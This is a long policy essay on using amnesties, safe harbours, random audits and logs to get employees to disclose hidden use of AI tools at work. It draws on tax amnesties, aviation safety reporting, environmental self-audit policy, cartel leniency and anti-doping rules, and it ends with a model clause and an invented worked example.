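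Ross and Buckwalter (2013), in *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties*, found that from 1982 to 2011, tax revenue just before state amnesties was higher when the amnesty had this exclusion than when it didn't. They estimate that deliberate delay accounted for 4.3–6.4% of what an average amnesty recovered, or 12.9–16.5% with a method that tries to correct for states' reasons for choosing the exclusion. The higher range depends on assumptions that are hard to check, such as that having no corporate income tax affects a state's revenue before an amnesty only by influencing whether it chooses the exclusion. Even the lower range is a good reason for an employer's amnesty to cover only AI use from before the announcement, though this leaves out someone who made an innocent mistake the week after.

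The overseer then decides what to waive. Tax amnesties typically waive fines but not the tax itself, according to Erdogdu (2022). The IRS waived less. Participants paid six years of back taxes with interest, plus penalties of 20% of the unpaid tax and 20% of the value of the hidden assets. In return they avoided criminal prosecution and a much larger fine. For someone with a million dollars abroad and 60,000 dollars in unpaid tax, the two penalties came to 212,000 dollars, while the usual fine for deliberately failing to report the account was 500,000 dollars per violation.

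An amnesty for undeclared AI use can spare an employee the penalty, but the work still has to be put right, just as a tax amnesty can waive penalties and still collect the unpaid tax. If a chatbot wrote code that was never tested, someone still has to test it.

The IRS kept its window open for about seven months, while Erdogdu says two to three months is typical. People need time to work out what they did, but a distant deadline lets them put it off. Someone who still has their chat history can probably list their AI use in an afternoon, so a few weeks should be enough for individual staff. A company that has to question hundreds of employees needs longer.

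Participants also had to hand over details of their accounts, their banks and the people who had helped them. These details help an authority find other evaders. An employer could ask staff which tool and account they used, when they used them, what kind of data was involved and what work was affected. It could also tell them to keep their chat history until someone has checked it. Asking staff to name colleagues would probably put many of them off, but the employer needs to know if a manager told staff to use a forbidden tool.

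Finally, the employer has to get better at finding hidden use once the amnesty window closes. Otherwise, people lose nothing by staying silent. The employer should therefore have its new checks ready before it opens the amnesty.

### Separating the amnesty from the threat

The IRS made its offer while the US government was breaking Swiss bank secrecy. A former UBS employee had revealed that the bank helped Americans evade tax. The government demanded details of 52,000 customers and obtained 4,450 names. It also signed agreements to exchange information with six tax havens.

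About 40,000 US residents disclosed a foreign account for the first time in each year from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did in 2009. If the number would otherwise have stayed the same, the campaign led about 50,000 more people to disclose accounts, worth about 100 billion dollars in total. Only about 15,000 people used the amnesty. Most of the others began to report their accounts without admitting to any earlier evasion, which Johannesen and colleagues call "quiet disclosures".

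Quiet disclosure avoided the amnesty's penalties but left people open to prosecution. The people most at risk seem to have preferred the amnesty. About 45% of its participants had a Swiss account, compared with less than 10% of the people the campaign led to disclose outside the amnesty. About 10% of that second group, but hardly any participants, had an account in the Cayman Islands, which the crackdown had not targeted.

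The 2009 amnesty collected a one-off 3.4 billion dollars in back taxes and penalties. The whole campaign also raised tax revenue by an estimated 0.6 to 1.2 billion dollars a year, mostly from quiet disclosers rather than people who joined the amnesty. If that increase lasted, the added revenue would exceed the amnesty's total within about three to six years.

Few of the quiet disclosers corrected their past reports: in 2009, only about 7,000 people outside the amnesty filed corrected account reports for earlier years, up from about 1,000 in a normal year. A tax authority may be able to accept this gap, but an employer worried about leaked data cannot, because an analyst who starts declaring her AI use in June may never mention the client files she uploaded in May. The strongest argument for an AI amnesty is therefore that it can uncover past use, since a credible threat of checks may be enough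 to change what people do next.

The US amnesty may also have encouraged evasion. Johannesen and colleagues cite a study by Langenmayr, which found that American-owned deposits in tax havens rose in 2009 compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and attributed the rise to the amnesty. The two findings could both be right, because Johannesen and colleagues counted people who came forward and could not observe anyone who had just started to hide money. Total deposits don't show which owners were paying their tax.

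Colombia ran a disclosure scheme from 2015 to 2017 and raised the penalty for joining from 10% to 11.5% and then 13%. *Can Wealth Taxation Work in Developing Countries?* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2019) reports that 40% of the wealthiest 0.01% of Colombians used the scheme to reveal hidden wealth. Most participants joined late, despite the lower penalty for joining early. According to ICTD's summary of the same research, which has the same title, most disclosed about six months after December 2016, when Colombia made tax evasion a crime with up to nine years in prison.

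By then the penalty was at its highest, so the threat of prison seems to have mattered more than the discount, though it was also the scheme's last year, and people often wait for a deadline. Another threat had appeared halfway through the scheme, when journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak of records on offshore companies. According to ICIJ's *How the Panama Papers spooked Colombia’s elite to own up about their wealth*, Londoño-Vélez matched leaked records with the tax filings of more than 1,200 Colombians and found that the leak led to a ninefold increase in disclosures.

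Neither country tried the threat without the amnesty, so it is unclear how much the amnesty added. A large employer could test this by announcing new checks for everyone and offering the amnesty first in a randomly chosen half of its departments. If 12% of staff in those departments disclose past use and 5% do elsewhere, the amnesty raised disclosure by about seven percentage points. The employer would have to keep quiet about any plan to extend the offer, or staff in the other departments would wait for it before disclosing.

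### Rewarding offenders and teaching people to wait

Leonard and Zeckhauser warn that amnesties may anger honest taxpayers. Similarly, an employee who gave up a useful chatbot because the rules forbade it has reason to resent a colleague who kept using one and now gets a pardon. It is little consolation that the colleague would probably have kept using it secretly without the amnesty. The terms should therefore leave offenders no better off than people who complied. Offenders should have to help repair any damage, and should get no better tools than colleagues who followed the rules.

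The other objection is that people learn to wait for the next amnesty. Suppose the analyst now has a clean record, so declaring costs her 60 dollars and hiding costs 100. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that an amnesty will clear her before a check finds her, hiding costs only 50 dollars, and she stops declaring. Malik and Schwab (1991), in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties*, reach the same conclusion with a model in which people learn how much evasion bothers them only after filing their tax returns. An amnesty lets those who regret evading correct their returns, but the more likely an amnesty is, the less income people report initially.

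Luitel (2005), in *Essays on value added tax evasion and tax amnesty programs*, counted 27 American states that had offered a second or third tax amnesty over 23 years. Repeat amnesties raised less money than first ones and tended to increase long-run revenue losses. Luitel and Sobel (2007) reported a similar finding. Examining three states separately, Luitel also found that amnesties in Maine and West Virginia raised revenue at first but lowered it in the long run, while Colorado's had no effect on revenue in the short or long run.

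Companies also appear to respond to amnesties by paying less tax. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *An Examination of Firms’ Responses to Tax Forgiveness* (2016), Shevlin, Thornock and Williams compare firms based in states that held an amnesty with similar firms elsewhere. Firms' state tax as a share of income fell by 0.64 percentage points after a first amnesty, 0.69 points after a second and 1.25 points after a third or later one.

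The researchers suggest that an amnesty leads firms to expect another and may also reveal that the state is bad at catching evaders. But their measure includes legal ways of paying less tax, so it does not show how much firms hid. States that offer repeated amnesties may also have had weaker tax offices to begin with, and the comparison can only partly account for this.

Studies of other places found less harm. Sanchez Villalba (2017), in *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties*, expected regular amnesties in the Argentine province of Tucumán to reduce revenue, but found no long-run effect. Islam, in *Tax Amnesty and Tax Revenue*, found that Ireland's successful 1988 amnesty did not noticeably change the trend in tax revenue either, although a small change could easily be missed in national totals. The estimated lasting effect on revenue therefore ranges from none to a loss, so it would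 be unwise to rely on an amnesty alone to make people more honest.

Alm and Soled, in *Tax Amnesties, Recidivism, and the Need for Reform*, propose letting each taxpayer use an amnesty only once. This reduces the reward for waiting for the next amnesty, though it doesn't deter someone who has never used one. The limit also requires a list of past participants. Employees may dislike such a list, so the employer should say from the start who can see it.

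An employer introducing its first clear rule on AI has a better reason to offer an amnesty than a government that is short of money. Many staff will not have known what they had to declare, and a pardon that comes with a new rule need not suggest weak enforcement. This reason applies only to the first amnesty, and if the employer announces another whenever a new kind of AI tool appears, staff will come to expect them. The International Monetary Fund's *An Economic Analysis of Tax Amnesties* (1989) concludes that lower penalties for people who report themselves may well be right in general, but that short amnesties are unlikely to raise enough revenue to justify the risk to future compliance. For later cases, a permanent rule that reduces penalties for staff who report themselves is better than another amnesty.

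Overseers may also be tempted to judge an amnesty by how many confessions it brings in. Mikesell and Ross (2012), in *Fast Money?*, argue that American states have shifted the purpose of tax amnesties from improving tax administration to raising money, and that most of the terms that raise more money work against the original aim. An employer that wants to announce a large number of confessions could make the same mistake by offering very generous terms or repeatedly extending the deadline.

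### Why no cyclist came forward

After the Lance Armstrong case, many people in cycling hoped for a truth and reconciliation process, in which riders would admit past doping in return for leniency. In January 2014 the sport's governing body, the UCI, set up an independent commission to investigate how doping had become so common. It could offer reduced sanctions to riders who confessed, and it interviewed people in confidence.

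According to *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015), the commission spoke to 174 people, about 15% of them current or former riders, but no rider came forward voluntarily to admit a violation. The only riders who offered information in return for a shorter ban were already serving a sanction.

The offer reduced the penalty without removing it, so a rider whose old doping was unlikely to be discovered had little reason to confess. The commission also couldn't require anyone to talk to it, and several people refused. It could punish people for lying only if they held a UCI licence.

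The commission also could not protect riders from other people in the sport. Marty and colleagues describe a code of silence in which riders discussed doping among themselves and shunned anyone who spoke about it publicly. One rider told them that confessing made it hard to find a new team, whereas dopers who simply served their ban often found a way back. Formal leniency does not make it easier for a rider who confesses to find a team. The commission was not surprised that nobody came forward, though its evidence doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

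An AI amnesty could fail in the same way. If an employer waives the official penalty but a manager remembers the confession when deciding on promotions, staff will soon notice. The safeguards for ordinary declarations, such as having someone outside the team read them and having managers declare first, matter even more here. A confession also stands out less if 50 people make one in the same week. The employer should publish only totals.

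The commission still learned a lot about how doping worked, because people who would not confess were willing to talk in confidence. An employer that only wants to know why staff avoid the approved chatbot can also talk to them in confidence, without offering an amnesty. It needs an amnesty when it has to connect a particular upload or piece of work with the person responsible.

### What an AI amnesty can recover

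An amnesty can give an employer an inventory of the tools people use and what they use them for. The inventory will be incomplete. If a survey suggests that there are 275 hidden users and 90 come forward, the employer knows what about a third of them did. The other 185 may well have more serious uploads to hide. The inventory is good enough for deciding which tools to approve, but not for estimating what share of use is hidden.

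An amnesty can also help an employer find out where data has gone. Once the employer knows the provider, the account and the date, it can have the files deleted, change any exposed passwords and warn the people affected. A prompt confession can shorten delays like the one in the Australian case, but someone may already have copied the data or used it to train a model.

The third gain is a list of work to check again. If 40 employees admit that a chatbot wrote part of their code, the employer can check the code that handles payments before internal scripts. To find out whether the amnesty also changed behaviour, the employer has to compare declarations from before the amnesty with those made well after it. If monthly declarations rose from 40 before the amnesty to 110 in the month after it, then fell to 45 a year later, the employer has learned about some past use but gained very little lasting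 compliance.

An overseer can waive only its own penalties. The table gives some examples.

| What someone admits | What the overseer can waive | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An employee put customer records into a personal chatbot account | Disciplinary action by the employer | Deleting the records, and telling customers or the authorities where the law requires it |
| A consultant used a chatbot on a report for a client whose contract forbade it | The firm's own penalty | Checking the report, and the client's rights under the contract |
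| An author published AI-generated data as real measurements | A ban on submitting to the journal | Correcting or retracting the paper |
| A student had a chatbot write an assessed essay | The university's misconduct penalty | Assessing the student on new work |

A confession can create a legal duty to act quickly, because data protection laws often give an organisation only a short time to report a serious breach after learning of it. An employer that receives 30 reports of leaked data in a week needs lawyers and security staff ready to deal with them. Before anyone confesses, it should also explain that it may have to pass on what they say to a client, a regulator or a court. It cannot promise that they will face no consequences, but it can promise not to discipline them for what they disclose by, say, 30 June, provided that the terms spell out any exceptions, such as stealing or selling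 data.

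## Standing protection for those who report themselves

An amnesty for past AI use ends on a set date, but people keep making mistakes. If the analyst pastes a client's file into a chatbot a week after the deadline, she again has more to lose by admitting it than by keeping quiet. A safe harbour gives her a permanent way to report it.

People use the term for three different rules. Immunity means that someone who reports their own breach faces no penalty. A reduced penalty is smaller than the one they would have faced if the overseer had caught them. Researcher protection stops a company from suing or banning outsiders who test its AI system and report flaws. In the comparison of c + s with qF, s is the penalty for declared use. Immunity sets s to zero, and a reduced penalty lowers it. Researcher protection changes neither c + s nor qF. It may happen to expose someone else's hidden use, but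 it gives that person no new reason to declare it.

Four older schemes offer immunity or a reduced penalty.

| Scheme | What the reporter gets | Deadline | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation safety reports | No fine or suspension | 10 days | Deliberate breaches, crimes, accidents, anyone with a recorded violation in the past five years |
| US environmental audit policy | No punitive fine, or 75% off it | 21 days | Repeat violations, serious harm, breaches of a court or agency order |
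| US cartel leniency | No prosecution | Before any other member, and promptly after discovery | Ringleaders, companies that forced others to join |
| Anti-doping reductions | Up to half off a ban for an unprompted confession, or up to three quarters for helping to catch others | For a confession, before notice of a test or charge | Confessions to what the authorities can already prove, help that leads to no result |

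### Pilots and a neutral recipient

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how this works. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that bears the reporter's name and sends it back without keeping a copy. It then deletes any other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA cannot use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of a breach in some other way, it may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot produces the stamped receipt. NASA does pass on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

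A report works like cheap insurance for the pilot. Suppose she strays from her assigned altitude, the FAA has a 10% chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost her 10,000 dollars. Filling in the form takes 50 dollars' worth of her time, doesn't make discovery any more likely, and saves her an expected 1,000 dollars in suspension costs.

NASA's role seems to have mattered a great deal. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the FAA had run a similar programme itself for about a year, but most aviation organisations distrusted the agency and opposed the programme. When NASA took over, the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA's version had also offered to waive penalties, so the waiver alone cannot explain the rise. But the organisations began recommending the programme to their members at the same time, so the change of recipient cannot fully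 explain it either.

The evidence that pilots need immunity is weaker. Eisenbraun repeats testimony that the FAA withdrew immunity from an earlier programme for reporting near misses after about a year, and that the number of reports then collapsed. But that programme began in 1968, and the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity to the end of 1971, so at least the timing in the testimony looks wrong. The testimony also came from aviation groups that were fighting to keep immunity.

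The scheme has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports. The other reports may still be useful, because a mistake that looks trivial in one report can reveal a badly drawn chart when 20 pilots make it. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

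An employer can't copy the scheme exactly, because it has to know who uploaded a file before it can have the file deleted. However, NASA's analysts contact some reporters for more details before they remove the names. An office that receives reports of AI use could work with the employee until the data is safe, then tell managers what happened without naming the employee.

### Companies that confess to paperwork

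The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes a similar offer to companies that discover they have broken environmental law. EPA explains that its fines have a punitive part, based on how serious the violation was, and a part that takes back what the company gained by not complying. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the punitive part. If it meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit, the punitive part is cut by 75%, and in both cases the agency can still collect the gain.

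The company has to report the violation before the authorities would probably have found it anyway, correct it within 60 days in most cases, and prevent it from happening again. The 21 days to report start when any employee has good reason to think that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't gain time by not asking. OpenAI would have missed such a deadline in the Medicare case, because its security team had documented the incident at least 29 days before the company emailed the Australian agency.

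*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared violations that companies reported under the policy with those the agency found through its usual enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but 17.0% of the others. In one list of 600 self-reported violations, 511 came from one telephone company that had failed to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. A missing report can be more dangerous than a small leak, so the researchers also compared the fines before discounts. These too suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious.

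The comparison is imperfect because inspectors choose where to look and may concentrate on pollution. Still, the policy gives companies good reason to report mainly small violations. Suppose a factory saved 40,000 dollars by not replacing a filter and, if caught, would have to repay that amount plus a punitive fine of 100,000 dollars. If it reports itself, it repays the 40,000 and also has to buy the filter. With a 20% chance of being caught, staying silent loses it 28,000 dollars on average, so it doesn't report. Another company saved 500 dollars by not filing a form and faces a punitive fine of 20,000. At the same 20% chance, it would lose 4,100 dollars on average by staying silent but only 500 by reporting, so it reports.

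The same is likely to happen with AI. An author who forgot to declare an AI translation can correct the record in five minutes, while one who used AI to generate data may have to retract the paper. A safe harbour that removes only the formal penalty will appeal mostly to authors with minor omissions. But undeclared AI use is itself a failure to report, so a scheme good at collecting missing paperwork is more useful here than against pollution.

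Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators treated self-reports as a sign of good behaviour and moved their enforcement efforts elsewhere. In a 2008 version of the study, however, they found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities that already had clean records. An employer should therefore keep people who report themselves in its random audits, particularly if they have broken the rules before.

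### Cartel members and athletes

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, for example to fix prices. The US Department of Justice promises not to prosecute the first member that confesses, provided that it cooperates and compensates the victims. Before 1993, prosecutors decided case by case whether to be lenient, and by their own count they received about one application a year. A reform then made leniency automatic for a company that came forward before an investigation had begun, and applications rose to about one a month. An employer that says it "may take self-reporting into account" offers something like the earlier case-by-case policy.

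Nobody knows how many cartels exist, so it is hard to tell whether leniency prevents them. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used the timing of discoveries instead. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should rise at once. If it also discourages companies from forming them, discoveries should later fall, because fewer cartels are left to find. In the United States, discoveries rose after 1993 and then fell below their earlier level. The fall could also mean that the remaining cartels had become better at hiding, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with leniency having encouraged many new ones.

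Applications for leniency fell sharply in many countries in the years after 2015. A common explanation is that victims had become more likely to sue, and leniency gives a company at most limited protection from their claims. On this explanation, c had risen while s stayed at zero. A consulting firm that promises its staff immunity could see self-reports fall in the same way if clients begin to sue the consultants themselves.

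Leniency programs for cartels also rely on each member's fear that another will confess first, but an employee who uses a chatbot alone at home has no accomplice who might confess first.

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who confesses when there is no other reliable evidence can have the ban cut by up to half. If the usual ban is four years and the chance of being caught is 5%, an athlete who stays silent faces an average ban of about ten weeks, while one who confesses faces at least two years. Unsurprisingly, no rider came forward voluntarily to the cycling commission. The code also takes a year off a ban of four years or more if the athlete admits the violation within 20 days of being charged. This saves the cost of a hearing but reveals nothing hidden, because the authorities have already made their case.

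The larger reduction in penalty for helping to catch others has been more productive. Several of Lance Armstrong's former teammates who testified against him received six-month bans instead of the standard two years. But most of them spoke only after investigators had approached them. An employer that already has some evidence could offer a similar reduction to learn who told a team to use a forbidden tool.

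### Getting more than trivial reports

Self-reporting depends most on a real chance of being caught. In a separate study of the environmental policy, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected or taken action against them. If an employer finds only 2% of hidden AI use, a safe harbour will mostly attract people with little to confess or a strong conscience.

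It also helps if the people who receive reports have no power to punish, though this probably matters more for individuals than for companies. Companies report to the EPA even though it also fines them, but they have lawyers to read the terms and can rely on a discount set out in advance, while an employee who reports herself still has to work with her manager the next day.

Correcting the problem quickly makes a report worth having, since an employer gains little from learning that a leaked password has been in a chatbot's records since May if nobody changes it. But the duty to correct the problem also makes reporting more of a burden. The employer can reduce that burden by lending a colleague to recheck the work or by moving the project's deadline. It should not make the person who reported do all the extra work at weekends.

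A declaration form that doesn't ask about trivial uses will prevent many trivial reports. Penalising people for reporting too much would be a mistake, because a trivial report is worth two minutes of reading if it brings in a serious one.

### Does protection become a licence to offend?

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver for pilots because he thought they were abusing it. According to Eisenbraun, Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

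John Burton, the congressman who led the inquiry into the plan, replied that 28% of the actions had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. If he was right, immunity was the main obstacle in only about a third of the cases. More importantly, the figures count penalties that the FAA could not impose, so they don't show whether pilots broke more rules because they expected protection.

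The two sides compromised. A report had previously protected everyone involved in an incident, but under the compromise it protected only the person who filed it. Pilots also had to prove that they had filed on time, and could not use the waiver if the FAA had found an earlier violation by them. That last limit now covers only the previous five years. It counts violations the FAA has found, not reports a pilot has filed, so she can report every mistake she makes without using up her protection. But if the FAA finds a violation, it can suspend her licence for a second one within five years.

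Aviation groups had feared that pilots would stop reporting if they lost immunity. But reports to the scheme rose from about 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Air traffic also grew enormously, so the limits may still have had some effect, but they clearly did not ruin the scheme.

The danger Bond saw is real, though. In Murphy and Stranlund's experiment, a low fine for disclosed accidents made students less careful. Suppose an employer catches 10% of forbidden uploads and fines employees 5,000 dollars for each one caught, so an upload costs them 500 dollars on average. If they can escape the fine by filling in a form, and the time and embarrassment would be worth 60 dollars to avoid, an upload that saves 100 dollars' worth of work becomes worthwhile.

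Excluding deliberate breaches solves most of this problem, but the aviation rule needs adjusting for AI. A pilot can drift off course by accident, but an employee who pastes 20 pages into a chatbot almost always means to do it. The employee may not realise, however, that a rule forbids it or that page 14 contains a client's bank details. The exclusion should therefore apply only to people who knew they were breaking a ban. Employers can make this provable by showing staff a short warning when they open a chatbot and recording that they have seen it.

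Excluding serious harm from the protection is riskier. It makes sense in aviation, where an accident usually comes to light whether or not the pilot reports it. But an employee who uploads 2,000 health records by mistake may be the only person who knows. If she would lose the protection because the leak is large, she has the most reason to keep quiet when her employer most needs to act quickly. It seems better to protect honest mistakes whatever their consequences, and to let the law deal with any harm to other people.

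### What AI proposals offer

Most proposals for an AI safe harbour focus on protecting researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls on policymakers and developers to protect auditors and independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Developers' terms of use can discourage such tests, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. The protection would cover both risks, provided that researchers follow agreed testing rules, disclose flaws responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this in their own contracts without waiting for a law.

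The proposal would help outsiders check what a developer says, but it offers nothing to a developer that wants to admit an undeclared use of its own model. Brundage and colleagues briefly discuss protecting developers from liability if they submit to audits, but warn that broad protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. Immunity for self-reporting carries a similar risk if a developer can get it with a vague report.

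Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) come closer in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They also recommend protecting outside researchers, and distinguish this from protecting developers. In a separate chapter, they discuss a system for reporting harm that AI causes after its release. They note that people often fail to report such events even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines, and that reporting may work better when the authorities combine it with a safe harbour or another incentive. One of their examples is the aviation scheme.

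The report leaves open who would qualify, what the protection would cover and how long a developer would have to report. It recommends starting with a narrow set of harms, because some systems in other fields required so much reporting that useful reports were lost among the rest. An undeclared internal model that has harmed nobody would probably fall outside such a system. Incident-reporting duties in recent AI laws raise related questions.

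Some laws already give companies partial credit for finding or reporting their own violations. Under the European Union's AI Act, national authorities that set a fine have to consider whether the company itself reported the breach. The act doesn't specify a reduction, so a company, like a cartel member before 1993, can't know in advance how much reporting itself would lower the fine. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing or, under certain conditions, an internal review. The defence rewards companies for looking for violations, but it doesn't depend on their telling the state what they found.

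### A model clause

An employer could adopt the following rule for its staff. A journal could use much the same rule for authors, replacing data protection with corrections to the paper.

> We will not discipline you for failing to declare a use of AI, or for using AI in a way our rules forbid, if you meet all five of these conditions: (1) you report it to the data-protection office within ten working days of realising that you may have broken a rule, and before we contact you about it; (2) you tell the office which tool and account you used, when, for what work and with what data, and keep the records until the office has checked them; (3) you help to protect the data and correct the work, starting as soon as you report; (4) you did not know at the time that our rules or a client's contract banned the use; and (5) we have not found you responsible for a similar breach in the past two years.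 If you miss a condition but report before we contact you, we will halve the penalty. The office will not give your name to your manager or to anyone who decides your pay or promotion, unless the law requires it.

The fourth condition excludes only people who knowingly broke a ban. Someone who deliberately left a permitted use off a form can still correct it within ten working days. A later correction halves the penalty, so people who hesitated too long still have a reason to come forward. The fifth condition follows the aviation rule and counts only breaches the employer found itself, so staff can report several mistakes without losing their protection.

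Suppose an accountant knows that she must not put client data into her personal chatbot. On Monday 2 March she has it summarise notes from a meeting. At a training session a week later, she realises that the notes included two clients' bank details, and she reports the mistake on 11 March. She saves the conversation for the office, which asks the provider to delete the data and warns the clients. She then checks the summary against her own notes. She meets all five conditions and faces no penalty, even if someone has already misused the bank details. The office sends all staff a short warning about meeting notes without identifying her.

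Suppose a consultant confirms in writing that he has read a client's ban on AI. The same evening he uploads the client's draft accounts to a chatbot on his phone. Three days later, a colleague who saw him do it says she is going to report him, and he reports himself to the office first. He is within the deadline and nobody has contacted him, but he knew about the ban, so he doesn't qualify for immunity. If the usual penalty is 5,000 dollars, he pays 2,500.

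He still had good reason to report. Silence would have cost him 4,500 dollars on average, because his colleague's report had a 90% chance of leading to a penalty. Without a witness, his chance of being caught would have been 2% and the average cost of silence 100 dollars, so the offer of half a penalty would not have persuaded him to report. Full immunity might have persuaded him, but it would also have let him decide to break the ban on the evening of the upload, knowing that he could avoid the penalty by filling in a form.

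## Combining the measures in an organisation with many users

An employer with thousands of staff usually needs several of these measures at once, because each misses people whom another can reach.

| Measure | What it needs | What it reveals | Whom it misses | What it costs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure incentives | A clear form, a real chance of detection, a reader with no say in pay | Current use and its purpose | People with the most to lose | Staff time, less information for managers | Many declarations, nearly all trivial |
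| Amnesty | A cut-off date, new checks ready when it closes | Past use, leaked data, work to check again | People who think nobody will find out | Resentment among staff who obeyed the rules | Few confessions, or declarations that soon fall back |
| Random audit | A complete list of work, access to drafts and logs | The rate of hidden use across all listed work | People who use private devices or whose work is not on the list | Checkers' time, some false accusations | Findings fall but surveys show no improvement |
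| Safe harbour | Fixed terms, an office that cannot punish | New mistakes, while someone can still fix them | People who knowingly broke a ban | Some loss of deterrence | Only trivial reports arrive |
| Third-party records | Accounts the employer pays for, a way to link them to people | Who used which tool, and when | People with private accounts, or models on their own computers | Privacy | Logged use falls but declarations don't rise |

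### How the measures affect each other

An amnesty gives people little reason to disclose their AI use if no checks follow, because staying silent is then no riskier than before. The disclosures can also improve those checks. If 100 people say which tools they used, the employer learns which services to look for in its network log and which to consider approving.

A safe harbour can undercut an amnesty if both offer the same terms for the same past breaches, because users then have no reason to meet the amnesty's deadline. The simplest solution is for the amnesty to cover use before a certain date and the safe harbour to cover use after it.

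If an organisation checks on AI use but offers no approved way to use AI, staff may just use it out of sight. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian operators of water, energy and communications services. Some warned that bans push staff onto personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". The Australian government's guidance *Manage unapproved AI use* describes shadow AI as often being a sign of unmet need. It advises employers to tell staff which tools are acceptable and to make it safe for them to disclose their AI use.

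The approved tool also has to work well. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) reports a survey by the technology company Ricoh in which 45% of workers said they used unapproved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly. In the same survey, 53% blamed approved tools that created extra work and friction. In the article, Emmanuelle Vaast, a dean at McGill University, recommends that employers find out what staff need before choosing tools, without granting every request.

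Good logs make a safe harbour less useful to the employer. If logs reveal 10% of forbidden uploads, about nine in ten self-reports tell the employer something new, but if logs reveal 95%, only about one in twenty does. Employees have more reason to report themselves when logs reveal most uploads, because the employer will probably find out anyway. Their reports can still be useful, since a log often shows that someone opened a chatbot but not what they pasted into it.

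### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A consulting firm has 2,000 staff, who produce about 2,000 work items a quarter, such as client reports, analyses and pieces of code. Its old rule required them to declare any use of AI, and 200 people did so in the last three months.

In January, an outside body surveys the firm's staff anonymously. It asks whether they have used AI for any of five listed purposes in the past three months without declaring it, and respondents use a die to disguise their answers, as in the earlier randomised-response example. Of the 1,200 people who answer, 30% say yes, which implies that 20% of staff, or 400 people, are hidden users. With 200 open users, the hidden share is 400/600, or 67%. The estimate from a control question about travel claims is within two points of the figure in the firm's accounts, so the answers seem usable. The firm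 also checks 100 random work items, with no penalties, and finds 14 undeclared uses.

In February, the firm asks staff what they use AI for and buys an approved chatbot. On 1 March, it replaces the old rule with a form that staff complete at the end of each project. The form asks about the five purposes, and the answers go to the data-protection office. The same day, the firm announces an amnesty for any use before 1 March, open for 60 days, and a standing safe harbour for use from then on. It also announces checks of another 100 items in each of April, July and October, covering only work that staff began after 1 March.

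Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* recommends a 30-day window and a short form covering the tool, its owner, the data and the decisions it may influence. The firm uses a similar form but allows 60 days because many of its projects involve several people, some of whom are away at client sites.

Each item has a 5% chance of being checked, and the firm expects a check to find half of the hidden use. Hidden use therefore has a 2.5% chance of being detected, and with a penalty of 5,000 dollars, hiding it costs 125 dollars on average. This gives someone who would lose 60 dollars by declaring their use a reason to declare it, but not someone who would lose 200 dollars.

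By the end of April, 100 people have used the amnesty, a quarter of the estimated 400. They report 30 uploads of client data, and the office gets most of the files deleted. Twelve people mention a transcription service that the IT department had never heard of.

| Invented figures | January | July | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who declared a listed use in the past three months | 200 | 320 | 600 |
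| Estimated hidden users (95% confidence interval) | 400 (320–480) | 640 (560–720) | 480 (400–560) |
| Hidden share | 67% | 67% | 44% |
| Undeclared uses in the latest 100 random checks | 14 | 8 | 11 |

In July, the hidden share is still 67%, based on an estimated 640 hidden users in a repeat survey. The new chatbot has encouraged more people to use AI, and open and hidden use have grown at the same rate. Without the survey, the scheme would look like a success, because the number of people who declare has risen by 60% and the checks find 8 undeclared uses instead of 14. The drop from 14 to 8 could easily be chance in samples of this size.

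The July survey also includes a question about why colleagues might leave something off the form. The most common answer is that the approved chatbot can't open large spreadsheets, so people photograph them and use a private account on their phones. This use leaves little trace in the drafts the firm checks.

Based on the survey, an estimated 55% of the 200 managers are hidden users (confidence interval about 42% to 68%), compared with 29% of other staff. The random checks have hardly covered managers, because the firm samples from a register of client work, which leaves out the budgets, board papers and hiring notes that managers mostly write.

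In August the firm pays for a tool that handles spreadsheets instead of doubling the number of checks. At 300 dollars each, the extra checks would cost another 30,000 dollars a quarter and mainly catch people who use AI on their laptops. The firm also adds managers' documents to the register and reserves 20 of the next 100 checks for them. Checkers start asking authors to explain in ten minutes how they produced the work, which may reveal AI use on phones that the drafts don't show. Managers also have to file their own declarations before they can remind their teams to file theirs.

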